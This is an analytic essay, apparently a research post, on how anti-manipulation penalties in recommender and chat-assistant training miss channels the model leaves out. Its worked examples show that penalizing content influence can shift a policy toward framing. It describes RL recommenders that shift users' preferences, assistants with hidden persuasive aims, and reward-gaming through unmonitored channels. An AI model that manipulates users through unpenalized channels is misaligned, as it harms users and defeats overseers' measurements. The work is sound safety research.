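# Influence channels left out of models of how AI interaction changes human preferences

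## What a model of preference change records

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or songs to show people next. At each step, the system shows a user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks something from it. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose the next slate from what it has recorded so far. Its reward is the number it is trained to increase, such as clicks or minutes watched. A chat assistant built on a language model also has a policy and a reward, but its action is a message rather than a slate, and its reward may be a thumbs-up.

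Psychologists have had evidence for decades that people's tastes change, but engineers have mostly designed these systems as if users' tastes were fixed. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt et al., 2022) reviews some of this evidence, including an experiment in which people repeatedly looked at pictures of invented products and rated the products' proportions about 0.2 points more attractive on a seven-point scale with each showing. A system that decides what people see will therefore change, to some degree, what they like.

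Some researchers propose to guard against the harmful kind of change by predicting it. They use a preference-dynamics model, usually learned from a platform's logs, to predict how a user's preferences will change under a given policy. Designers then subtract an anti-manipulation penalty from the reward in proportion to the predicted change, which they usually measure from a baseline, the path of preferences they are prepared to accept. A channel is a route by which the system's choices change what a person wants or believes. Designers choose what the model includes, and the penalty does not cover an omitted channel, which is one that affects the person but has no variable in the model.

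### Why long-run training rewards changing the user

A myopic recommender, trained only on the next click, gains nothing by changing the user's future tastes. A recommender trained on total reward over weeks can gain by changing them, because some tastes are easier to serve than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this difference. The platform may have more content for certain tastes, and people who strongly like one kind of content may engage more than people with mild preferences.

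In an invented example, a user with broad interests brings in 5 units of engagement a day. If the user is given a narrow diet of content, engagement falls to 4 units a day for ten days, but the user's taste then narrows and engagement rises to 7. Over a hundred days, the narrow diet brings in 670 units and the broad one 500. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error towards the largest total reward, will tend to find the narrow diet if it explores enough, whether or not anyone intended it.

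Simulations support this on a small scale. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned a policy that worked by shifting the simulated users' content preferences. Long-run objectives are also now ordinary industrial practice. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for deeper sessions and for users adopting uses beyond their established interests. Pinterest deployed these rewards on several parts of its platform after randomised comparisons showed gains in engagement and retention. The rewards enter its ranking models as extra prediction targets, a much milder method than the reinforcement learning in the simulations, and wider interests may well be good for the people who acquire them. Still, one of the training targets is now a change in what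 users go on to do.

A myopic recommender has no incentive to plan changes in users' preferences, but it still causes them. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a myopic policy moved users in the same direction as a long-run one, but less far. They therefore propose forecasting how a policy would affect users before it is deployed, and penalising it if the forecast differs too much from a baseline.

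### A model learned from slates and choices

The method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, the vector uₜ, and each item of content as a vector x with the same number of entries. Engagement with an item is the inner product uₜ·x, the sum of the products of the entries in matching positions. In the experiments the vectors have two entries and a length of one, so each preference vector and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. For a user at 130°, engagement is 1 with an item at 130°, about 0.64 with an item at 80° and about −0.77 with an item at 270°.

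At each step the policy uses the history of slates and choices to produce the next slate, sₜ, from which the user picks an item, xₜ. Carroll and colleagues assume that users pick by the conditional logit rule, under which the probability of choosing item x is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by exp(β x·uₜ). The number β sets how closely choices follow preferences. When β is zero, the user picks at random from the slate, and when it is high, the user nearly always picks the best match.

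They have to assume some such rule because the logs contain choices but not preferences. Without a fixed link between the two, an algorithm would have to infer the hidden preferences, how they change and how they produce clicks, all from the same data. Earlier simulations of preference shift specified the whole law of change by hand, so assuming only the choice rule is an improvement, though it is still a strong assumption. When they gave the model a moderately wrong rule, its predictions were still good, but larger errors in the rule made them worse.

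The user's preferences, uₜ, are part of a hidden state, zₜ, which also contains whatever else governs the user's behaviour over time. The method makes no assumption about the structure of this state, so it may hold anything, including moods. The next hidden state depends on the previous one and on the slate, and the paper writes this as P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ). The system's action enters this expression only as sₜ.

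Nobody observes zₜ, so the method infers it from the user's choices. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, takes in the slates and choices up to time t and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. The choice rule uses that distribution and the next slate to predict the next choice. Training compares the prediction with the user's actual choice and adjusts the network. Different preferences can explain the same choices equally well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but report no trouble from it in their experiments.

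The trained network replaces the user in forecasts of a new policy's effect. The policy produces a slate, the network simulates a choice, both are added to the history, and the loop repeats up to the chosen horizon. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of preferences. Two further networks handle the harder case in which the old policy has already shifted users' preferences. One infers a person's initial preferences from later behaviour, and the other estimates how those preferences would have changed if a different policy had served the person from the beginning. Accuracy on this counterfactual task was somewhat lower than on the others.

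### Distance from a safe path

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define good or bad changes of preference. They name a few paths that they are willing to trust, call them "safe shifts", and treat a large departure from them as a warning. Write bₜ for the preferences a user would have at time t on a safe path. The distance between what the policy did and the safe path is then

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·bₜ ]

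where E is the average over the randomness in users' choices. The formula takes the items that the user picked under the policy, scores them with the preferences the user now has, scores them again with the safe-path preferences, and adds up the differences. Take a user who would have stayed at 130° but has drifted to 270° and now picks items there. Each item scores 1 by the new preferences and −0.77 by the old ones, so every step adds 1.77 to the distance. A user who never moved adds nothing.

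Two baselines can serve as bₜ. The first is the user's initial preferences, u₀, held constant. The paper calls this very crude, since people's tastes change anyway and nobody wants a system that works to freeze them. The second is what the paper calls natural preference shifts, the path that preferences would take if the slates were random. Ideally, this baseline would describe a person who could look through all the content there is, without anyone selecting it for them. No data exist for such a person, but random slates at least remove the policy's power to select. Neither baseline covers every harmless change, so the penalty will sometimes fall on a harmless policy.

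The training objective is engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences minus ν₂ times the distance from the random-slate path. Since each distance contains the engagement term, this equals (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) times engagement, plus ν₁ times the score of the chosen items under initial preferences, plus ν₂ times their score under random-slate preferences. With both weights at one third, the three scores count equally, as they do in the experiments. The penalties therefore reward items that the same person would also have liked before using the system or under random slates. Each score is the product of an item vector and a preference vector.

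### The test in simulation

Testing the metrics requires knowing what users really prefer, which no log contains, so Carroll and colleagues simulated the users. They adapted the simulated behaviour from an economic theory of "chosen preferences". At each step, a simulated user expects the coming feed to resemble the present one and shifts towards preferences that the coming feed seems likely to satisfy, while partly keeping their current preferences. Curmei and colleagues object that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether this effect occurs in recommendation at all. The objection carries some weight because the two papers share an author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

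Users began with preferences clustered around 130°. The designers made β vary around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so that people near 270° chose much more predictably and yielded more engagement. They did this to make sure there was an incentive to manipulate users. They trained the user model on three quarters of the 10,000 logged trajectories, each ten steps long, and checked it on the rest. The recommenders under test could choose among six slate distributions, each centred on a different direction of the circle.

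In what the paper calls oracle training, the policies interacted directly with the simulated users, and the metrics were calculated exactly from the true dynamics. The scores below are cumulative averages over 1,000 trajectories, with standard errors under 0.1.

| Policy | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under random-slate preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
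| Long-run RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) without the penalty produced the most engagement, but with items that users would have been indifferent to under their initial preferences. It had moved most users to one region of the circle. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to both baselines, and the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent, which the paper describes as slight but a company might not. The penalised policies were trained to maximise the sum, so a high value mainly confirms that the training worked. Whether the users are better off depends on how far one trusts the baselines.

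A real platform would have no access to the true dynamics, so the authors repeated the exercise using the learned model to both train and evaluate the policies. The ranking did not change. Under the true dynamics, policies trained inside the learned model scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model, however, gave the unpenalised policy 7.17, more than twice its true score, chiefly because it overestimated the policy's agreement with the random-slate path (1.48 against a true −1.83). Its errors therefore favoured the manipulative policy. More varied logs might reduce this error, because the model includes the variable it misestimates, but more logs of the same kind will not add a variable the model leaves out.

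These 2022 results come from simulation, and no one appears to have published a trial of the penalty on real users since. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that the results would carry over to real users. They expect real preferences to change through beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about the feed, and they warn that capturing this might take far more data. Access to users is another obstacle. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) notes that researchers who want to evaluate this kind of algorithm on people rely on large industry platforms. It adds that a related family of models, built for algorithms that learn by trial which option gives the best results, lacked evidence that preferences shift at all over the short periods in question.

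### What the inputs leave out

The learned model takes in slates and choices. Its inputs don't include how the system worded or introduced an item, the time of day the user saw it, the user's mood, what the user's friends were saying, what the user read or did elsewhere, or how much the user had come to depend on the service.

The simulated world had none of these things either. The recommender could only pick one of six slate distributions. The simulated users had to choose an item at every step, so they could not close the app and do something else, though the authors note that adding a "none of these" option would fix that. The users' only belief was about what the feed would show next. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the penalty steers a policy away from harmful slates when slates are its only means of influence, but it provides no evidence about policies with other means.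 The penalty would not apply to influence through an unrecorded route, as the next section proves.

A learned model can partly absorb these influences through its open-ended hidden state. Suppose the old policy showed political items mostly late at night, when people are tired. The network will attribute part of the effect of the late hour to the political items, and its forecasts will be accurate as long as the policy keeps that schedule. If a new policy shows the same items at noon, or gardening videos at midnight, the effect on the user changes but the forecast does not, because the hour is not among the inputs.

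Other published models have the same limit, and most are simpler. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) updates a user's preference p after each recommended item q to p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one, where η is the step size. People therefore move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. With η at 0.1, a user whose liking for an item starts at 0.5 reaches about 0.83 after ten showings. The paper also studies a recommender rewarded for agreement with the user's initial preferences, and gives conditions under which it can keep preferences nearly still. This result covers only the influence of recommended items, because nothing else in the model can change preferences.

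Curmei and colleagues formalise three psychological effects. Mere exposure draws preferences towards whatever the user sees, operant conditioning moves them towards pleasant surprises and away from disappointments, and hedonic adaptation pulls them back to a personal resting point. All three are computed from a history of preference vectors and item vectors. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, that it ignores the difference between seeing an item and consuming it, and that the models need testing on data before anyone applies them to a real system. The product-picture experiment in their literature review is a good reason to want more inputs. Each showing raised ratings by 0.2 points on average, but by only 0.03 when it drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, so the manner of showing the same item changed the effect roughly sevenfold.

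Later work on recommenders follows the same pattern. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), a user's profile changes under the influence of an inherent profile and the item just consumed. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) simulates a news platform whose recommender receives only past recommendations and clicks. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that many more factors probably affect real political opinion.

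Two papers are partial exceptions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) includes other people by covering recommenders that draw on a user's social network, and it also covers users who cut back their consumption to resist drift. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and gives the presentation of information its own variable, separate from the system's action, in the equation that updates preferences and beliefs. The model is a theoretical sketch without supporting data, and it assigns that variable to designers and institutions, while the learned policy determines only the action. This division suits a feed with a fixed layout, but not a chat assistant, which chooses how to present information in every sentence.

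### From picking items to holding a conversation

The models above assume that a recommender picks from a catalogue in which each item has a known, usually fixed, vector. An assistant composes its output, so it can word the same fact in many ways. A designer could adapt the 2022 recipe by replacing slates with messages, but would then need a way to turn each message into a vector. If the vector records only topic and stance, the model treats two messages with the same topic and stance as identical, even if they affect the reader differently.

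An assistant's policy can also draw on what users volunteer about themselves, which often reveals much more than clicks do. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns, without measuring this, that a personalised model could select the arguments, emotional appeals and framings most likely to overcome a particular person's resistance. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sort chat assistants' manipulative outputs into those that distort users' beliefs, those that get users to use the system longer or more often, and those that steer users' decisions. A content-only model can easily represent distorted beliefs but can hardly represent prolonged use.

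Researchers have measured belief change in real people over single conversations. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an assistant running on GPT-4o for everyday advice, over five to ten exchanges. In some conditions the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The results of four existing methods for detecting manipulation did not correlate with how far beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the shift directly reached correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they explained 9 to 25 per cent of the variation. Some of the rest is surely noise in the ratings, but a penalty based on such a predictor would still miss much of the change that a short chat produces, apart from any change over months.

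Six channels are missing from the content-only models, and a chat assistant can act through all of them:

- Framing is the way the assistant words and orders what it tells the user, as when it describes an operation by the nine patients in ten who survive or by the one who dies.
- Timing is the moment at which a message arrives, as when the assistant brings up a paid subscription at one in the morning to someone who would have shrugged it off at noon.
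- The user's emotional state is a channel when the assistant alters a mood and the mood alters the decision, for instance by dwelling on a health worry before it mentions a supplement.
- The user's contacts come in when the assistant affects other people who then affect the user, as when it drafts a sharp message to a sister and her reply hardens the quarrel.
- Life away from the platform changes when the user acts on advice, for example by dropping an evening class, and the logs hold no trace of what the class would have done for them.
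- Reliance grows when the assistant encourages people to bring it more and more of their lives, as in an example from Shen and colleagues in which a lonely user reads that the assistant "can be the one place you come to".

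## Why an influence missing from the model costs the assistant nothing

A short calculation shows why the anti-manipulation penalty does not reach an omitted channel. Write R(π) for the reward that a policy π earns, Ŝ(π) for the shift in preferences that the preference-dynamics model predicts under π, and λ for the weight of the penalty. The objective is then

J(π) = R(π) − λŜ(π)

If the model takes in only content, Ŝ(π) depends only on which content the policy shows. Now take two policies, A and B, that show the same content but word it differently. The model predicts the same shift for both, so the penalties cancel:

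J(A) − J(B) = R(A) − R(B)

When the model predicts the same shift for two policies, the weight λ cancels out of the comparison, and training will favour whichever policy earns more reward. Suppose both policies recommend the same savings account. Policy A adds that most people of the user's age already have one and that the rate may not last, while policy B gives the rate and the terms. If A earns a reward of 8, B earns 6 and the model predicts a shift of 2 for each, A's objective is 2 higher than B's for any λ. For example, the objectives are 6 and 4 when λ is 1, and −12 and −14 when λ is 10.

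Using slightly more framing adds no penalty, because the model's prediction does not depend on the framing. With the content held fixed, training therefore increases framing until more of it would not raise the reward, just as it would if there were no penalty.

The cancellation is exact when the forecast relies on simulated choices, as in the method of Carroll and colleagues. Designers could instead feed the model real clicks from people who saw the framing. If policy A's wording wins more clicks, the model's estimate of how much those users like savings accounts goes up, and the penalty covers part of the framing's effect, mislabeled as a change in liking. The penalty still misses framing that changes what someone believes without changing what they click that week.

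### Three conditions for harm

Many things affect users without appearing in the model, and most of them do not matter to a penalty. An unwanted influence escapes the penalty and grows under training when three conditions hold together:

- The policy controls the channel. An assistant that writes its own sentences controls framing, whereas a feed that sends every notification at nine in the morning does not control timing.
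- Using the channel raises the reward that training actually optimises.
- The penalty's estimate stays the same when the policy uses the channel more.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a graphical test that corresponds to the conditions on control and reward. They draw a diagram with arrows from the system's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. For a single decision, the system can have an incentive to control a variable, such as a user's political views, only if a chain of arrows runs from the action through that variable to the reward. A penalty adds a second chain, from the action through content and predicted shift, that lowers the objective. An omitted channel has the first chain but not the second, so influence through it can raise the reward without being penalized.

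### Training wholly inside the model

The condition on reward can fail when policies are trained on simulated users, as in Carroll and colleagues' work, because the simulation supplies both the engagement and the predicted shift. If the simulated users respond only to content, a pushy message and a plain one earn the same engagement. The policy then gets no reward for framing during training and learns no incentive to use it.

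The assistant may still influence people by accident, since every message has some framing. If it starts training with a habit of giving survival rates rather than death rates, it will keep doing so, because nothing in the simulation rewards or punishes the habit, and it will nudge thousands of patients towards surgery. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which removes the incentive to control a variable but doesn't prevent side effects on it. They call a variable "stable" if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but regard proving stability as an open problem.

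Training inside a model also introduces errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their real values. A content-only model rates two framings of the same content equally, which doesn't count as a reversal, but it can reverse the order of policies that differ in both content and framing. For example, it may rate a policy with slightly better content at 10 and its rival at 9, when the first policy's hectoring tone drives people away and lowers its real value to 7. The paper proves that if the set of possible policies is rich enough, such a pair always exists unless the model ranks every policy correctly, or the policies are all equal in the model or in reality. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which any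 reversal stays below a chosen size.

Few chat assistants fit that description. Developers commonly train them on scores from a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between answers, which takes the whole message as input. If they then add a penalty based only on topic and stance, framing affects the reward but not the penalty, so all three conditions hold. The conditions also hold for a recommender trained in simulation once its developers start updating it on real clicks.

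### An example with two channels

A small example shows how much damage a partial penalty can do. Let c be the amount of influence the assistant exerts through content and f the amount it exerts through framing, with neither below zero. Each unit of either moves the user's preferences by one unit and brings in one unit of reward. Heavy influence puts people off, at a cost to the reward of (c² + f²)/2, and there is a further cost of cf/2 when the assistant uses both, perhaps because someone who has already had three recommendations for a product has less patience with a hard sell. The model predicts a shift of c, since it has no variable for f. The policy therefore maximises

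(1 − λ)c + f − (c² + f²)/2 − cf/2

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 1 − λ − c − f/2 = 0 for content and 1 − f − c/2 = 0 for framing. The solution is c = 2/3 − 4λ/3 and f = 2/3 + 2λ/3, for any λ up to 1/2.

Without a penalty, content influence c and framing f are both 2/3, and the user's preferences shift by 4/3. Setting λ to 1/2 reduces c to 0 and raises f by half, to 1. The predicted shift is now zero, so a designer who looked only at the prediction would conclude that the assistant had stopped influencing people. The true shift is still 1, down from 4/3, and the company's reward has dropped from 2/3 to 1/2. Raising λ further changes nothing, because no content influence is left to remove.

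If a unit of framing does as much harm as a unit of content, the penalty still reduces total harm a little. But framing may well do more harm, since a user can see which products an assistant recommends but not the wording it decided against. If framing does three times as much harm per unit, the penalty raises total harm, c + 3f, from 8/3 to 3.

The term cf/2 produces this result by making content and framing substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as substitutes, as economists do, when more effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. When the penalty pushes content down, the marginal cost of framing falls. Without the term, the best framing is 1 whatever the penalty, and the penalty only removes some content influence. If the term's sign is reversed, content and framing become complements, and a penalty on content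 also reduces framing. That could happen where framing depends on content. For example, an assistant that recommends fewer products has fewer chances to warn that stocks are running low.

| Content and framing are | λ | c | f | Predicted shift | True shift | Harm (c + 3f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (−cf/2) | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Substitutes (−cf/2) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
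| Independent (no cf term) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Independent (no cf term) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 7/2 |
| Complements (+cf/2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Complements (+cf/2) | 1/2 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 3 | 19/3 |

The table's rows are best compared in pairs, because changing the sign of the term also changes how much the assistant gains from influence in the first place. The predicted shift falls in every pair, but harm rises only with substitutes.

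The example generalizes if we replace cf/2 with kcf, where k is between 0 and 1. Each unit of content influence that the penalty removes then adds k units of framing, so the penalty does more harm than good if a unit of framing is more than 1/k times as harmful as a unit of content. In the example k is 1/2, so framing would have to be more than twice as harmful. Someone judging a real penalty would need to estimate both k and how harmful framing is relative to content, and a model with no variable for framing can't provide either.

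### Teachers and test scores

Economists have studied the same problem in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The paper cites a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

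In the model, a teacher divides effort between a task the employer can measure, such as basic skills, and one the employer can't, such as higher-order thinking. The employer pays a bonus at rate α on the measured task. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of a little more of each task, with the measured one first. Let C₁₂ be the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. If the teacher does not mind risk, the best bonus is

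α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

When the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should set the bonus below the full value of the measured task. The bonus can be negative even for a task the employer wants done. When the tasks are complements, the bonus should be higher. The formula assumes that teachers put some unpaid effort into the unmeasured task, which Holmstrom and Milgrom defend by arguing that people enjoy their work up to a point.

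In the two-channel example, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 1/2, the same rate at which framing replaces content. Just as a bonus for measured good work draws effort away from unmeasured good work, a penalty on measured influence pushes a policy towards unmeasured influence. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that the best bonus depends on interactions in the worker's costs but not on interactions in the employer's benefits. Designers setting a penalty therefore need to know whether content and framing substitute for or complement each other in earning reward. Whether the two compound each other's effect on the user matters much less.

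In extreme cases, they advise dropping the bonus altogether. They describe a builder whose work is worthless without care and courtesy, which the contract can't measure. The best contract then pays a fixed fee with no reward for finishing on time, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. For an assistant, the equivalent is to weaken the reward for engagement instead of penalizing one of the routes to it. In the example, halving the reward per unit of influence through both channels would lower c and f to 1/3 each, and harm would fall from 8/3 to 4/3. The designer would not have to know that the second channel was framing, though the company would give up some engagement it may have wanted for good reasons.

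The analogy is loose in two respects. The penalty for a teacher's effort is tiredness, whereas cf/2 stands for how users react, which can change as they get used to the assistant. The school also knows that creative thinking exists, even if it can't score it, while a designer may not have thought of the channel at all. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its reward without doing what its designers intended. It argues that the theory suits AI particularly well because the structure of an AI's performance measure is unusually transparent.

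### When framing and content go together in the logs

The example assumed that the model estimates the effect of content correctly. It often won't, because the old policy's framing probably varied with its content, as the late hour did with the political items in the earlier example. Suppose the true shift is c + f, and that the old policy saved its warmest wording for the products it promoted most, so that f rose by 0.8 on average with each extra unit of c. A model fitted to content alone will estimate that a unit of content shifts preferences by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 units. Statisticians call the extra 0.8 omitted-variable bias. In general, if a unit of content has effect a and a unit of framing has effect b, the estimated effect of content is

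a + b × Cov(c, f)/Var(c)

where the covariance measures how far the two move together in the logs and the variance how much content varies.

Such a model passes the usual check. In held-out logs, users with c = 1 had an average framing of 0.8 and an average shift of 1.8, which matches the model's forecast. But the penalty depends only on content, so the assistant can increase framing without increasing the penalty. If a new policy keeps c at 1 and raises f from 0.8 to 2, the true shift rises from 1.8 to 3 while the forecast stays at 1.8. A designer could still reasonably think the penalty covers framing, because the forecast includes its average effect in the logs.

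The bias also distorts the penalty on content. With an estimated effect of 1.8, the policy in the example is penalized 1.8λ per unit of content. It gives up content influence when λ is only about 0.28, so it moves into framing sooner. If the old policy had instead used its strongest framing on the content it showed least, so that f fell by 0.8 for each unit of c, the estimated effect would be 0.2. Removing content influence would then take a λ of 2.5, and the penalty would be weak even on the channel it was built for.

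Randomising the framing while collecting the logs would remove the correlation between framing and content, which would make the penalty for content's influence correct. The assistant would still receive no penalty for framing's influence until the model included a variable for framing.

### A baseline with the same framing

The choice of baseline can hide an influence channel even when preferences are measured perfectly. Suppose a company learns its users' true preferences by surveying them directly, then compares people who receive personalised recommendations with people who receive random ones. Both groups use the same app, read descriptions in the same persuasive style and get the same notification at 11 p.m., so the comparison can miss the influence of these shared features.

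The first group shifts by c + f and the second by c₀ + f, where c is the effect of the chosen content, c₀ is the effect of random content, and f is the effect of the framing. The difference is c − c₀, so the framing cancels out. With c at 0.2, f at 1 and c₀ at 0, the company would report an influence of 0.2 when the app had moved its users by 1.2. Making the wording twice as forceful in both groups would not change the reported figure. This comparison measures the effect of choosing the content, which is often what the company wanted to learn, but it can't support a claim about the effect of the product.

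Using each person's initial preferences as the baseline avoids the cancellation, since the app had not yet affected them, but it also penalises ordinary changes of taste. Designers could also give the baseline group plain wording and notifications at random hours, but they can only do this for channels they have thought of.

The default action in Farquhar and colleagues' method needs the same care. The method trains a system as if the user's state were whatever it would have been under a fixed default. If a designer set the default to "the same message with neutral content", delivered in whatever tone the policy has adopted, the default would change with the policy's framing, and the incentive that the method was supposed to remove would come back.

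### Theorems on objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general case of an objective that omits some of the things people care about. They describe the world by L attributes. People want more of each attribute, and each has a minimum value. A shared constraint limits the attributes, so at the limit, increasing one means decreasing another. The designer can include only some of the attributes in a proxy objective, which rises with each attribute it includes. A robot then increases the proxy step by step and, given enough time, as far as possible.

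Their first theorem is that every left-out attribute ends at its lowest possible value if this process settles down. If a left-out attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could give up some of it to get more of an included attribute. The minimum may still be tolerable.

By the second theorem, whatever proxy the designer chose, optimisation eventually takes human utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that the floor of a left-out attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when the set of possible states above any given utility is compact, which roughly means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The proof starts from the state with the best proxy score among those above the given utility level. The robot can raise the score further by trading away a left-out attribute, so full optimisation must lead out of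 that set. The theorem applies if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical conditions hold.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Maximizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a utility of about 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

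Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks, and the true reward dropped in five of the nine cases. In one case, policies managed an epidemic under a reward that ignored political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before visible signs of infection, which kept both illness and average restrictions low but would have been hard to defend to the public.

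### Updating the objective, and how far the results carry over

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask what happens if the designer can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot can be arbitrarily wasteful, the safest course is to switch it off at once, since in the worst case it destroys a great deal of a left-out attribute for a tiny gain. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an attribute only to increase one in the proxy. The designer then fills the proxy with the attributes that people currently care about most, relative to how much room they use up. Near the present state, any gain in such a proxy is a real gain. If the designer updates the proxy often enough to keep up with the robot's changes to the world, each step is an improvement until the top attributes matter equally. A robot that also leaves attributes outside the proxy untouched between updates can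 reach the best possible state.

It makes sense to apply a limited penalty to the channel that does the most harm at the margin, and to keep checking which one that is. In the two-channel example, penalizing framing instead of content at λ = 1/2 would give c = 1 and f = 0, so harm would be 1, compared with 3 when content is penalized.

The theorems apply only in part. An omitted channel matches a left-out attribute if "freedom from influence through framing" counts as something people value and the assistant can trade away for reward. But the theorems assume that giving up a left-out attribute always makes room for more of a counted one, and that isn't true of manipulation, which eventually drives users away. In the worked example, framing stopped at 1 because more pressure would have reduced reward. The theorems therefore support the prediction that the assistant increases unpenalized influence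 until more would reduce its reward, but not the prediction of unlimited harm.

The mapping is inexact in other ways too. In their model, the proxy either contains an attribute or doesn't. A preference penalty contains the user's preferences but counts only the changes that come through content, so that attribute has to be split by cause before the theorems fit. Their robot also optimises without limit, whereas developers stop training at some point and often keep the policy close to the model they started from. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, show that such restraint can make a flawed objective useful, although a sufficiently capable system pursuing the same fixed objective would bring about a catastrophe. Their proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals little about the value of others, which is a strong assumption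 about human preferences. They add that designers can patch any single failure once they have found it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, updating the proxy depends most heavily on the assumption that the designer observes the entire state of the world before choosing the next one. The designer of a preference penalty observes only slates, messages and clicks. Moving the penalty from content to timing, for example, requires someone to have thought of timing as a channel and measured its effect.

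## Listing every way the assistant can affect a user

Designers can search for channels methodically by starting from the choices the deployed product makes. A chat assistant chooses the wording, order of points, tone and length of each reply. It also chooses when to message the user first, what to remember about them, which memories to bring up and what to suggest next. The language model itself may make only some of these choices, since a separate scheduler often sets the time of notifications and another program selects the stored facts that the model receives.

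Training can't exploit a choice that never varies, but some choices that look fixed do vary. Suppose a product team compares notifications at 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. and keeps the hour that brings more people back. The company has optimised the hour for the reward, even without a neural network, so the hour belongs on the list.

For each choice, the designer asks whether the logs contain it, whether the preference-dynamics model includes it, and whether the penalty depends on it. The answers can differ. Most chat services keep transcripts, so the logs contain the wording, but a model that reduces each message to topic and stance leaves the wording out. A model might include the user's mood because mood helps predict clicks, while the penalty counts only changes in taste.

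A designer can test whether the penalty accounts for urgency by rewriting 500 logged replies in a more urgent tone, keeping the facts the same, and recomputing the penalty. If the total is identical, the penalty ignores urgency. If it changes a little, the designer still can't assume that the penalty is measuring urgency, because the step that turns messages into vectors may have mistaken the urgent tone for a slightly different topic.

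### Causal influence diagrams

These questions show which choices escape the penalty, but not whether training gives the system any reason to use them. To find that out, the designer needs a map of what affects what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a suitable one, the causal influence diagram. It is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to increase, and chance nodes for everything else. In the paper's running example, an app recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. Fitness depends on intake and on physical activity. The app can't observe physical activity, so it relies on a step count.

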